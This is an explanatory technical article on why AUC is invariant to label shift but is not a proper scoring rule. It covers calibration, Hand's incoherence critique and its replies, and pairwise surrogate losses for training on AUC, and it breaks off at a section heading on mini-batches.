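# Training classifiers on AUC for changing class balance, and why AUC is not a proper scoring rule

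## Background: class balance, the ROC curve and scoring rules

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, by convention the positive class (the fraudulent payment, the tumour) and the negative class (everything else). It learns from labelled examples and is then used on unlabelled cases. The share of positives, called the class balance, prevalence or base rate and written π, can differ greatly between the two. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest payments, so that it has plenty of frauds to learn from, and then runs it on live traffic, where one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. The class balance π falls from 0.5 to 0.001.

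Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 90% of frauds and 5% of honest payments. On data like the training set, with 1,000 of each, it raises 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so about 95% of alarms are real. But 100,000 live payments include only 100 frauds. The detector catches 90 of them and also stops 4,995 honest payments, so fewer than 2% of alarms are real, even though the detector hasn't changed. A change in class balance can also make predicted probabilities wrong. The blog post *model scores is a questionable concept* describes a model built on balanced data whose predictions averaged far more than the true share of positives. For years its writer called such outputs "model scores" rather than probabilities, but later decided they were bad probabilities, with the wrong base rate.

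One proposal is to train the model on a quantity that does not depend on class balance. The usual candidate is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on the order in which the model ranks its cases. However, *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) states that AUC cannot be a proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome. A model could therefore achieve the highest possible AUC and still give unusable probabilities.

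### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers give each case a numerical score, with higher scores for cases the model predicts are more likely to be positive. The score can be a probability, a rating from 0 to 100, or any other real number. To turn scores into classes, we pick a threshold and treat every case at or above it as positive.

Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake is worse. The blog post *a generalization of roc auc for binary classifiers* came out of a project at Redwood, an AI safety group, that needed a classifier to find snippets of text in which someone is injured. The team was willing to discard a lot of harmless text to catch nearly every injury, so it needed a low threshold. A bank that loses customers when it blocks legitimate payments would set a higher one.

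The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of positives that score at or above a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that do. The bank's detector has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Each rate is calculated from one class only, so it doesn't depend on the size of the other class.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar work in the Second World War. Five cases are enough to draw a curve. Suppose two positives have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three negatives have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

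| Threshold | Positives at or above it | Negatives at or above it | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |

As the threshold falls, the ROC curve steps up at each positive and to the right at each negative. Its height is 1/2 for false positive rates between 0 and 1/3, and 1 from there to a rate of 1. The AUC is the area under the curve, 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

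We can get the same number without the curve by pairing each positive with each negative, which gives six pairs. The positive at 0.8 outscores all three negatives. The positive at 0.4 outscores the negatives at 0.3 and 0.1 but scores below the one at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so a positive picked at random from these cases outscores a randomly picked negative with probability 5/6.

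This is no accident of the example. Each negative adds one step to the right, and with n₀ negatives the step has width 1/n₀. The height of the curve over that step is the share of positives that the threshold has already passed, in other words the share that outscore this particular negative. Adding up the strips averages that share over all the negatives, and the average is just the fraction of positive–negative pairs in the right order. If a positive and a negative tie, the curve climbs diagonally across their rectangle and cuts it in half, so a tie counts as half a pair. In symbols, with n₁ positives that have scores sᵢ and n₀ negatives that have scores tⱼ,

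AUC = (number of pairs with sᵢ > tⱼ + ½ × number of pairs with sᵢ = tⱼ) / (n₁ n₀).

The numerator is the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians used long before machine learning did to test whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. Byrne (2016), in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, distinguishes the empirical AUC, which is calculated from a particular set of cases, from the theoretical AUC it estimates, which is the chance that a random positive from the whole population outscores a random negative. The empirical AUC is undefined when all the cases fall in one class, because there are no pairs to compare, and Byrne sets it to 1/2 in that case. If one case in a thousand is positive, about six in ten random samples of 500 cases contain no positives.

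An AUC of 1 means that every positive outscores every negative. Random scores give an AUC of 1/2 on average, and an AUC below 1/2 means that reversing the ranking would improve it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring the five scores above changes them to 0.64, 0.16, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 but keeps their order, so the AUC is still 5/6.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability. A forecaster states a probability p that a case is positive, the outcome arrives, and the rule turns the two into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat that number as a reward to make as large as possible; in machine learning it is more often a loss to make small, and the difference is only a minus sign. The two rules in widest use, written as losses, are these:

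- Log loss is −log p if the case turns out positive and −log(1 − p) if it turns out negative.
- The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the case turns out positive and p² if it turns out negative.

If a forecaster gives a case a 0.8 probability of being positive and it turns out positive, the log loss is 0.22 (with natural logarithms) and the Brier score is 0.04. If it turns out negative, the log loss is 1.61 and the Brier score is 0.64. The Brier score dates from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, and Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic rule back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. Their version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so for a yes-or-no event it is exactly twice the one above, but this doesn't change how it ranks forecasts or whether it is proper.

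Now suppose the forecaster believes the true probability is q but can report any probability p. A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, reporting p = q minimizes her expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a higher expected loss, so a forecaster who wants to minimize it must report what she believes.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper. Absolute error, for example, assigns a loss of 1 − p to a positive and p to a negative. If q is 0.3, a forecaster who reports 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while one who reports 0 has an expected loss of only 0.3. The rule therefore rewards forecasters for reporting the more likely outcome as certain instead of giving their actual probability. Accuracy, which checks only whether p falls on the correct side of one half, is proper but not strictly proper, because reporting q gives the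 best expected score but so does any other number on the same side.

Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, and for a single yes-or-no outcome the proof is short. With probability q the case is positive, so the expected log loss of the statement p is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Its slope is

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is positive for every p between 0 and 1. The slope is therefore negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. The only minimum is at p = q. For the Brier score, expanding the squares gives

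B(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not involve p, and the first is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else.

Under both rules, forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score, but the penalties for missing it are very different. If a payment has a true fraud probability of 0.001 and the forecaster says 0.0001, her expected Brier score gets worse by less than a tenth of one percent, while her expected log loss rises by about 18%. This difference follows from how the two rules weight decision thresholds. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper scoring rule amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from simple decisions, each with its own threshold and its own penalties for false alarms and misses. Gneiting and Raftery show that the Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, while log loss puts much more weight on those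 near 0 and 1, which makes it more sensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare events. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses the same representation to evaluate medical classifiers over a chosen range of class balances.

Meteorologists have graded forecasts this way for decades, but machine learning researchers mostly have not. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) reviewed papers from the ICML, FAccT and CHIL conferences and found that they mainly used measures that fix a threshold in advance or cover only the top-scoring cases.

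AUC does not quite fit the definition of a scoring rule, because it scores a whole list of cases at once and cannot score a single case. Byrne extends the definition to cover lists, but even then AUC is not proper in general.

### Calibration, discrimination and label shift

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 1,000 payments a fraud probability of 0.2 and about 200 of them are fraudulent, it is calibrated at 0.2. Gneiting and Raftery stress that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. The same model can therefore be calibrated in one population and badly miscalibrated in another, as with the bank's detector.

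Discrimination is how well the scores separate positives from negatives, regardless of the scores' scale. A model that scores every fraudulent payment 0.51 and every legitimate one 0.49 discriminates perfectly and has an AUC of 1. But it is badly miscalibrated, because it gives every legitimate payment a 49% chance of being fraud. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes the general point that AUC measures only discrimination, not calibration.

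It is just as easy to build a model that is calibrated but cannot distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. A model that gives every payment a fraud probability of 0.001 is calibrated in live traffic, where one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, but its AUC is 1/2 because all payments get the same score. In weather forecasting, a prediction that repeats the long-run average every day is called a climatological forecast.

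A proper scoring rule penalizes poor discrimination and poor calibration in one number, so its rankings can seem odd. In live traffic, the model that separates frauds perfectly has a Brier score of 0.24, while the model that cannot separate them at all has a far better score of 0.001. Changing the first model's forecasts of 0.51 to 1 and 0.49 to 0 would reduce its score to zero. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* uses this kind of recalibration to measure discrimination on the Brier scale, by subtracting the score of the model's recalibrated forecasts from the score of the constant forecast.

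Label shift is a change in the class balance π while the distribution of features (the measurements the model uses) within each class stays the same. Suppose a hospital develops a blood test on a ward where half the patients have a disease, then offers it in a town where one person in a thousand has it. This is a label shift if sick people in the town have the same distribution of blood values as sick people on the ward, and likewise for healthy people. The bank assumed label shift when it applied the 90% and the 5% to live traffic. If live frauds look different from the ones in the training set, the bank has to measure the 90% again.

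## Is class balance what will change, and what does AUC average over?

People who train a classifier often don't know how common positives will be where it is used. The bank can look up last month's fraud rate, but fraud rates change, and a hospital that shares its blood test with other hospitals may never learn how common the disease is among their patients. Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (2001) proposed comparing classifiers by their ROC curves, which don't change with the class balance or the seriousness of a mistake, and waiting to choose a classifier and threshold until the conditions are known. Their method keeps the whole curve, whereas training on AUC reduces it to one number to maximize.

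For that to work, class balance has to be the only thing that changes. AUC also has to weight the parts of the curve in a way that suits the user, and this second assumption is much harder to justify.

### Why label shift leaves AUC unchanged

Under label shift, the distribution of features within each class is the same in the old and new populations. A trained model computes its scores from the features alone, so the distribution of scores within each class is also the same. AUC depends only on how a random positive's score compares with a random negative's, so it doesn't change, whatever π is. The true and false positive rates at each threshold don't change either, so the whole ROC curve stays the same.

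For example, in the earlier table the positives scored 0.8 and 0.4, the negatives scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and five of the six pairs were in the right order, so AUC was 5/6. If we replace each negative with 100 copies of itself, 500 of the 600 pairs are in the right order, and AUC is still 5/6. But precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls. At a threshold of 0.5, it drops from 1/2, with one true alarm and one false one, to 1/101, with one true alarm and 100 false ones.

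The proof covers a fixed model, but the balance of the training set can still matter because different training data produce a different model. In *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, Weiss and Provost (2003) measured this effect for decision trees on 26 data sets. Within each data set, they fixed the number of training examples and varied the rarer class from 2% to 95% of them, while keeping the test set at its original balance. Training on the natural balance generally worked well when they measured error rate, while a balanced training set generally worked well for AUC. A likely reason is that a model trained on only 2,000 payments can't learn much about fraud if just two of them are frauds. The bank's 1,000 frauds and 1,000 honest payments are therefore a sensible training set for ranking, even though fraud is much rarer in live traffic.

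### The best ranking is the same at every balance

Let f₁(x) be the probability of seeing features x in a positive case and f₀(x) the probability of seeing them in a negative one. Their ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with features x is positive are

P(positive | x) / P(negative | x) = π/(1 − π) × f₁(x)/f₀(x).

Changing the class balance multiplies every case's odds by the same number, so it can't change how the cases rank. Suppose one patient's blood values are 20 times as common among the sick as among the healthy, and another's are 5 times as common. On a hospital ward where half the patients are sick, their probabilities of disease are about 95% and 83%. In a town where one person in a thousand is sick, they are about 2% and 0.5%. The first patient is still more likely to be sick, and so is still the one to examine first.

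No other ranking has a higher AUC than this one. Take two people, one sick and one healthy, without knowing which is which, and call their features x and x′. The chance that the sick one is the person with features x is

f₁(x) f₀(x′) / [f₁(x) f₀(x′) + f₀(x) f₁(x′)],

which is above one half exactly when x has the higher likelihood ratio. Putting the higher ratio first is therefore the best bet for every pair, and AUC is nothing but the share of pairs in the right order. Again π plays no part.

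A model that has learned the true probabilities at one class balance ranks cases by their likelihood ratio, so it has the highest possible AUC at every balance. This weakens the case for training on AUC, because those true probabilities also minimize expected log loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on AUC couldn't improve on the ranking from log loss, however far the balance moved. It could only have an advantage when data or model flexibility is limited, and only experiments can show whether it does.

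### When the features change too

Label shift holds by construction when someone changes the class balance by sampling each class separately. If the bank kept a random 1,000 of last year's frauds and a random 1,000 of last year's honest payments, the frauds in the training set look like last year's frauds in general. Labeling can still break the assumption. Weiss and Provost point out that a payment the bank refunded as fraudulent may have been legitimate, so someone has to verify these payments before training on them. If the verification keeps only the blatant cases, the frauds in the training set are easier to spot than the live ones.

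When the world rather than a sampling scheme changes the class balance, it helps to ask whether the class causes the features or the features cause the class. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* argues that label shift is a reasonable assumption in much of medicine because the disease causes the symptoms. If an illness becomes more common, each sick person's body still reacts to it in the same way. In weather forecasting, the features cause the class, since today's atmospheric conditions produce tomorrow's rain. If it rains more next month, those conditions have changed, and the distribution of features within each class will usually have changed too.

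Suppose it rains on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days, and a forecaster states exactly those probabilities. In a season with equal numbers of both kinds of day, it rains half the time and the forecasts have an AUC of 0.90. In a drier season, only 10% of days have low pressure, so it rains on 18% of days and AUC falls to 0.74. The probabilities are still correct, and the ranking is still the best available. A forecaster who mistook this for label shift and rescaled the odds to match the new share of rainy days would change the correct forecast of 90% on low-pressure days to 66%.

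Geoffrey Webb and Kai Ming Ting raised this objection in 2005, in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance under Varying Class Distributions*. They warned against trusting ROC curves to predict performance at a new class balance when the class depends causally on the features, or when a class contains subgroups whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett and Peter Flach replied that the criticism applies mainly to problems like the weather, and that the ROC curve can be expected to remain valid in some real problems of the other kind.

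The reply is fair about causal direction, but even where the disease produces the symptoms, AUC can change with the mix of subgroups. Suppose severe cases outscore 95% of healthy people on the blood test and mild cases outscore only 60%. On the ward, where nine in ten cases are severe, AUC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915. If only two in ten of the cases found by screening in the town are severe, AUC there is 0.67, even though the biology is the same.

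A change in subgroups can also change which ranking is best, which didn't happen in the weather example. If thieves switch from large purchases abroad to strings of small transfers, the likelihood ratio for small transfers rises. A model trained on the old frauds will then rank small transfers too low, whether it was trained on AUC or log loss.

### Checking for label shift

*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) uses the invariance result to test for label shift. Label shift can't change a model's AUC, so if the AUC differs between the two populations, the change between them isn't label shift.

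To run the test, the bank needs labeled live payments. It can sample confirmed frauds and honest payments separately, because AUC doesn't depend on the ratio between them. The measured AUC will still vary by chance. With 100 frauds and an AUC near 0.9, the standard error can be as large as 0.03, so a drop from 0.91 to 0.89 could easily be chance, but a drop to 0.75 would be evidence of a real change. The frauds also have to be representative, which they won't be if the bank confirms only the ones its own detector caught.

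Passing the test doesn't prove label shift. If a software update adds 0.1 to every live score, AUC stays the same but the old threshold produces far more false alarms. Checking whether the true and false positive rates have each changed, at the thresholds the bank might use, would catch this.

Unlabeled payments allow a weaker check. Under label shift, the live population is a mixture of the old positives and the old negatives, with a new share q of positives. The share of payments that set off an alarm must then be

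q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate.

The bank's detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If it stops 6.7% of live payments, the formula gives a fraud rate of 2%. If the rates at a stricter threshold are 60% and 1%, then about 2.2% of live payments should score above that threshold. If 4% do instead, no single fraud rate fits both figures, so something besides the class balance has changed.

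This works badly when positives are very rare. If the true fraud rate is one in a thousand, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate moves the estimate of q by more than the fraud rate itself.

### AUC as accuracy averaged over class balances

If the check shows that only the class balance will change, AUC will be stable, but it also has to be useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proves that if a model's scores are calibrated, its AUC is its accuracy averaged over a range of class balances. The proof is short and follows below.

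First rescale the scores so that they are calibrated in a population with equal numbers of positives and negatives. This doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change AUC. Let g₁(t) and g₀(t) be the densities of the scores among positives and negatives, and let m(t) = ½g₁(t) + ½g₀(t) be the density over the whole balanced population. Calibration means that a share t of the cases with score t are positive, so

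½g₁(t) = t m(t) and ½g₀(t) = (1 − t) m(t).

Now move to a population whose class balance is 1 − t. The odds for a case with score s become (1 − t)/t × s/(1 − s), and they pass 1 when s passes t. Someone who wants as many correct classifications as possible will therefore put the threshold at t. Positives make up 1 − t of the population and negatives t, so the accuracy is

A(t) = (1 − t) × TPR(t) + t × TNR(t),

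where TPR is the true positive rate and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of negatives below the threshold. Finally, average this accuracy over values of t drawn from the model's own scores in the balanced population:

∫ A(t) m(t) dt = ½ ∫ TPR(t) g₀(t) dt + ½ ∫ TNR(t) g₁(t) dt.

The integral with TPR is the probability that a random positive scores at least as high as a random negative, and the integral with TNR is the probability that it scores strictly higher. Without ties, both equal AUC. With ties, the first integral counts each tie fully and the second does not count it, so their average counts each tie as half, as AUC does. The average accuracy therefore equals AUC with or without ties.

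The paper's preprint has an extra factor of ½ in front of the average accuracy. This must be wrong, because accuracy never exceeds 1, so the formula would cap AUC at ½ even for a perfect model. The proof drops a factor of 4 when it moves to balanced data, and a factor of ½ from each of two terms that it later adds. Restoring these factors removes the extra ½.

A worked case confirms this. Let the calibrated scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the balanced population, so that m(t) = 1, g₁(t) = 2t and g₀(t) = 2(1 − t). Then TPR(t) = 1 − t² and TNR(t) = 2t − t², and the accuracy works out to A(t) = 1 − t + t². Its average over t is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Calculating AUC directly, as the integral of 2(1 − t)(1 − t²), also gives 5/6. (That the five-case example has the same AUC is a coincidence.)

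AUC does average over class balances, as its supporters hope, but the model's own scores, rather than the user, determine which balances. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* concludes that AUC comparisons are unreliable even between models trained on the same data.

Two hypothetical fraud detectors show how serious this problem can be. Detector A scores half of all frauds above every honest payment and gives all other payments the same lower score. Detector B scores half of all honest payments below every fraud and gives all other payments the same higher score.

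| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Shares of fraud that AUC averages over | 0 (weight 1/4) and 2/3 (weight 3/4) | 1 (weight 1/4) and 1/3 (weight 3/4) |
| Best accuracy when 10% of payments are frauds | 95% | 90% |
| Best accuracy when 90% of payments are frauds | 90% | 95% |

The two detectors have equal AUCs, but these are averages over different populations, two of which contain only one class. On 100,000 live payments with 100 frauds, detector A catches 50 frauds without stopping any legitimate payments. Detector B can catch all 100, but only by also stopping 49,950 legitimate payments. A bank would choose A despite the equal AUCs.

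This is consistent with the result about the best ranking, because a model that ranks by the full likelihood ratio would be at least as good as either detector at every balance. Neither detector does that, and which of two imperfect rankings is better depends on the balance. Real models are imperfect, so a training method that maximizes AUC has to trade one part of the curve against another without any information about where the bank will operate.

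### Hand's charge of incoherence and the reply

The statistician David Hand had objected to AUC on similar grounds long before. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) framed the problem in terms of costs. For any ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, each model has a threshold that minimizes total cost. If nobody knows the ratio in advance, it is natural to average the minimum cost over a range of plausible ratios.

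Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, set out Hand's algebra before disputing its meaning. If the thresholds follow the same distribution as the model's own scores, and the two costs add up to 2, the average minimum cost is

4π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

Maximizing AUC is therefore the same as minimizing an average cost. But a threshold corresponds to different cost ratios in different models, so AUC averages over a different spread of ratios for each model. Hand compared this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimeters. How much worse it is to miss a stomach cancer than to give a false alarm depends on the disease, not on whether the hospital uses logistic regression or a decision tree.

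Misclassification costs and class balance affect the best threshold in the same way. Making a miss nine times as costly moves the threshold exactly as far as multiplying the odds of a positive by nine. Hand's result, which is about costs, and the theorem about average accuracy, which is about populations, are therefore nearly the same calculation.

Flach and colleagues accepted the algebra but rejected the assumption that users always find the best threshold. Many don't know how to, they argued, and the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on the next. In their alternative, the user picks a case at random, uses its score as the threshold, and only then meets a cost ratio, with every way of dividing the total cost between misses and false alarms equally likely. The expected cost is now

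2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + ½[π² + (1 − π)²].

It still falls in a straight line as AUC rises, and the spread of costs is the same for every model.

For balanced classes, the formula reduces to an average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate over all thresholds. In the earlier five-case table, taking the mean of the two rates in each of the six rows and then averaging over the rows gives 23/36, or about 0.64. Flach and colleagues' formula for small samples gives the same value for an AUC of 5/6. Even a perfect ranking averages only 0.75 in a large sample, because most randomly chosen thresholds are bad.

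AUC isn't mathematically incoherent, because there is a way of using classifiers under which it measures every model by the same standard. But it's an odd way to use them, since the threshold has nothing to do with the costs or the class balance. A bank that knows frauds are rare and roughly what they cost would never choose a threshold like that.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, pressed the point by leaving costs out altogether. Put every model's scores on the scale of true probabilities, keep the class balance fixed, and draw the threshold from the model's own scores. The expected accuracy is then

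½[π² + (1 − π)²] + 2π(1 − π) AUC.

Picking cases uniformly still gives each model a different distribution of probability thresholds. They argue that it would be irrational to expect a threshold of 0.9 if the model is a logistic regression but rule it out if the model is a random forest. This objection applies to the part of Hand's approach that Flach and colleagues kept in their proposal. The formula also means that AUC has little effect on expected accuracy when positives are rare. If one case in a thousand is fraud, raising AUC from 0.5 to 1 raises expected accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

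Hand and Anagnostopoulos allow an exception when investigators can examine only a fixed share of cases. The threshold then has to depend on the scores, because it must select exactly that share, and averaging over possible shares treats all models alike. However, AUC gives every share from 0 to 100% the same weight, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate. A bank that can check 100 of every 100,000 payments cares about the top 0.1% of the list, but AUC gives half of its weight to policies of checking more than half of all payments.

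On the narrow question, Hand's argument is stronger for anyone who will set a threshold carefully. Flach and colleagues are right that the ranking interpretation of AUC still holds. The chance that a random positive outscores a random negative means the same thing for every model, and Hand did not criticize that interpretation.

The difference also changes rankings in practice. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) compared automatic systems that judge whether a text is faithful to its source, using both AUC and the accuracy expected in use. A question-answering system called Q2 ranked third on average AUC but first on average accuracy. On one data set, BLEU, an old measure based on word overlap, ranked eleventh by AUC and second by accuracy.

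Hand's remedy, the H measure, uses the same distribution of cost ratios for all models, with most of the weight near equal costs. Flach and colleagues showed that the H measure is a variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its distribution is no less arbitrary than a uniform one. As Hand acknowledged, the H measure also depends on the class balance, so it lacks the insensitivity to class balance that made AUC attractive.

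## How to train a model on AUC

Suppose the bank has checked that only the fraud rate will change, has weighed Hand's objections, and still wants the model with the highest AUC. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work on AUC itself, so people who train on AUC minimize a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. They need a surrogate that leads to the right ranking and a way to compute it without comparing every positive with every negative.

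### Why gradient descent can't use AUC directly

In the five-case example, the only pair in the wrong order is the positive scored 0.4 and the negative scored 0.6. If training raises the positive's score to 0.5, or even 0.59, the order of the cases stays the same, so AUC is still 5/6. At 0.6 the two cases tie and AUC jumps to 11/12, and just above 0.6 it jumps to 1.

AUC is therefore a step function. Its slope is zero on every step, so the gradient is the same at 0.59 as at 0.4, even though 0.59 is closer to success. Hillman and Hocking (2023), in *Optimizing ROC Curves with a Sort-Based Surrogate Loss*, give this as the reason gradient descent cannot maximize AUC directly. Searching for the best ranking by other means is usually too slow because the exact problem is often NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric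 Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, point out that accuracy has both problems too. Ordinary classifiers therefore also train on a surrogate loss, usually log loss.

### Pairwise losses

Let the margin m of a pair be the positive's score minus the negative's. One minus AUC is the average, over all pairs, of a step function that equals 1 when m is negative, ½ when it is zero and 0 when it is positive. A pairwise loss replaces the step with a function φ that has a useful slope:

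L = (1 / (n₁ n₀)) Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(sᵢ − tⱼ),

where sᵢ and tⱼ are again the scores of the positives and the negatives. The slope determines how hard gradient descent pulls on each pair. The table gives this pull, −φ′(m), for a badly misordered pair, a tied pair and a well-separated one.

| Loss | φ(m) | Pull at m = −5 | Pull at m = 0 | Pull at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
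| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 12 | 2 | −4 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 148 | 1 | 0.05 |

The negative entry for squared loss means gradient descent pushes the scores of a well-separated pair back together. The 148 for exponential loss means one badly misordered pair can outweigh a hundred others, which is a problem if the pair is misordered only because of a labeling error.

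The pairwise logistic loss is the log loss for predicting which of two payments, one fraudulent and one honest, is the fraud. If the model gives the real fraud a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the fraud's score minus the honest payment's score, the log loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).

Here is the pairwise logistic loss on the five cases:

| Positive | Negative | Margin | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
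| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.332 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.550 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |

The average loss is 0.579, and the misordered pair has both the highest loss and the strongest pull. The gradient for one case is the sum of the pulls from all its pairs, divided by six, the total number of pairs. Gradient descent raises the positives at 0.4 and 0.8 at rates of 0.242 and 0.193, and lowers the negatives at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at rates of 0.167, 0.142 and 0.126. If the scores could move freely, one step of size 1 would move the positive at 0.4 to 0.642 and the negative at 0.6 to 0.433, and AUC would be 1.

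In a real model the scores can't move independently, because they all depend on the same parameters. Each pair contributes its pull multiplied by the difference between the gradients of its two scores, and the parameters move by the average of these contributions.

The misordered pair supplies only 21% of the total pull, hardly more than the 17% it would supply if all six pairs pulled equally. This is because the scores lie between 0 and 1, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. Multiplying all five scores by ten leaves AUC unchanged but raises the misordered pair's share of the pull to 67%. A network trained on the pairwise logistic loss should therefore use its raw output, before any function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.

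### Which surrogates lead to the best AUC

A surrogate is useful only if minimizing it also maximizes AUC. In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, Gao and Zhou (2012) call a surrogate consistent if this holds in the limit of unlimited data. Formally, for every data distribution, any sequence of scoring functions whose expected surrogate loss approaches the lowest possible value must also have AUC approaching the highest possible value.

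They prove that φ is consistent if it is convex, differentiable and never increasing, with a negative slope at zero. Logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses meet all these conditions. Plain squared loss does not, because it rises again once m passes 1, but Yang and Ying (2022), in *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI*, list it as consistent too. They are right. Setting the derivative to zero for each possible set of features shows that the best score rises in a straight line with the probability of being positive in a balanced population, and that ranking is the one by likelihood ratio. (Yang and Ying also describe Gao and Zhou's condition as necessary. It is only sufficient, as squared loss demonstrates.)

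Hinge loss is inconsistent. Suppose three kinds of payment are equally common and have fraud rates of 40%, 45% and 60%. For any two kinds on their own, hinge loss is lowest when the riskier kind scores exactly 1 higher. But three scores can't all be exactly 1 apart. Hinge loss across all three is lowest with scores of 0, 0 and 1, which tie the first two kinds even though the second is riskier.

The tie is stable. If the score of the 45% kind rises by a small amount ε, the loss on its pairs with the 40% kind falls by (0.45 × 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.55)ε = 0.05ε. The loss on its pairs with the 60% kind rises by (0.60 × 0.55 − 0.45 × 0.40)ε = 0.15ε, because that gap is now less than 1. The total loss therefore rises, and gradient descent returns the score to 0. The tie reduces AUC from 0.589 to 0.578, and more data can't recover the difference. Gao and Zhou's proof uses a general version of this three-point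 example.

Hinge loss is inconsistent because of its sharp corner at m = 1. Gao and Zhou show that rounding off the corner, even over a tiny interval, makes the loss consistent. Hinge loss is also consistent when the features completely determine the class, but this is rarely true of fraud.

Consistency is a weak guarantee in practice. It assumes that the model can represent any scoring function, and even then it guarantees a near-best AUC only when the loss is very close to its minimum. Gao and Zhou prove that the shortfall in AUC is at most twice the square root of the excess logistic loss, so their bound guarantees an AUC within 0.01 of the best only if the average loss is within 0.000025 of its minimum.

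Wrong labels call for a different kind of surrogate. Charoenphakdee and colleagues recommend symmetric losses, for which φ(m) + φ(−m) is a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^m), a smoothed version of the step. Suppose a share u of the payments labeled as fraud really are frauds, and so are a share v of those labeled honest, with u larger than v. If the errors are random within each class, a share u(1 − v) of the labeled pairs are correct and a share (1 − u)v are reversed. In the rest, both payments belong to the same class, and symmetry makes their average loss K/2 whatever the model does. If L is the loss on correctly labeled data, the loss on the bank's data is

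u(1 − v)L + (1 − u)v(K − L) + constant = (u − v)L + constant.

The same model therefore minimizes both, and the bank doesn't need to know u or v. However, a nonnegative symmetric loss can't be convex, so gradient descent may get stuck. The sigmoid loss also has a gradient close to zero for badly misordered pairs.

### Pairs within a mini-batch

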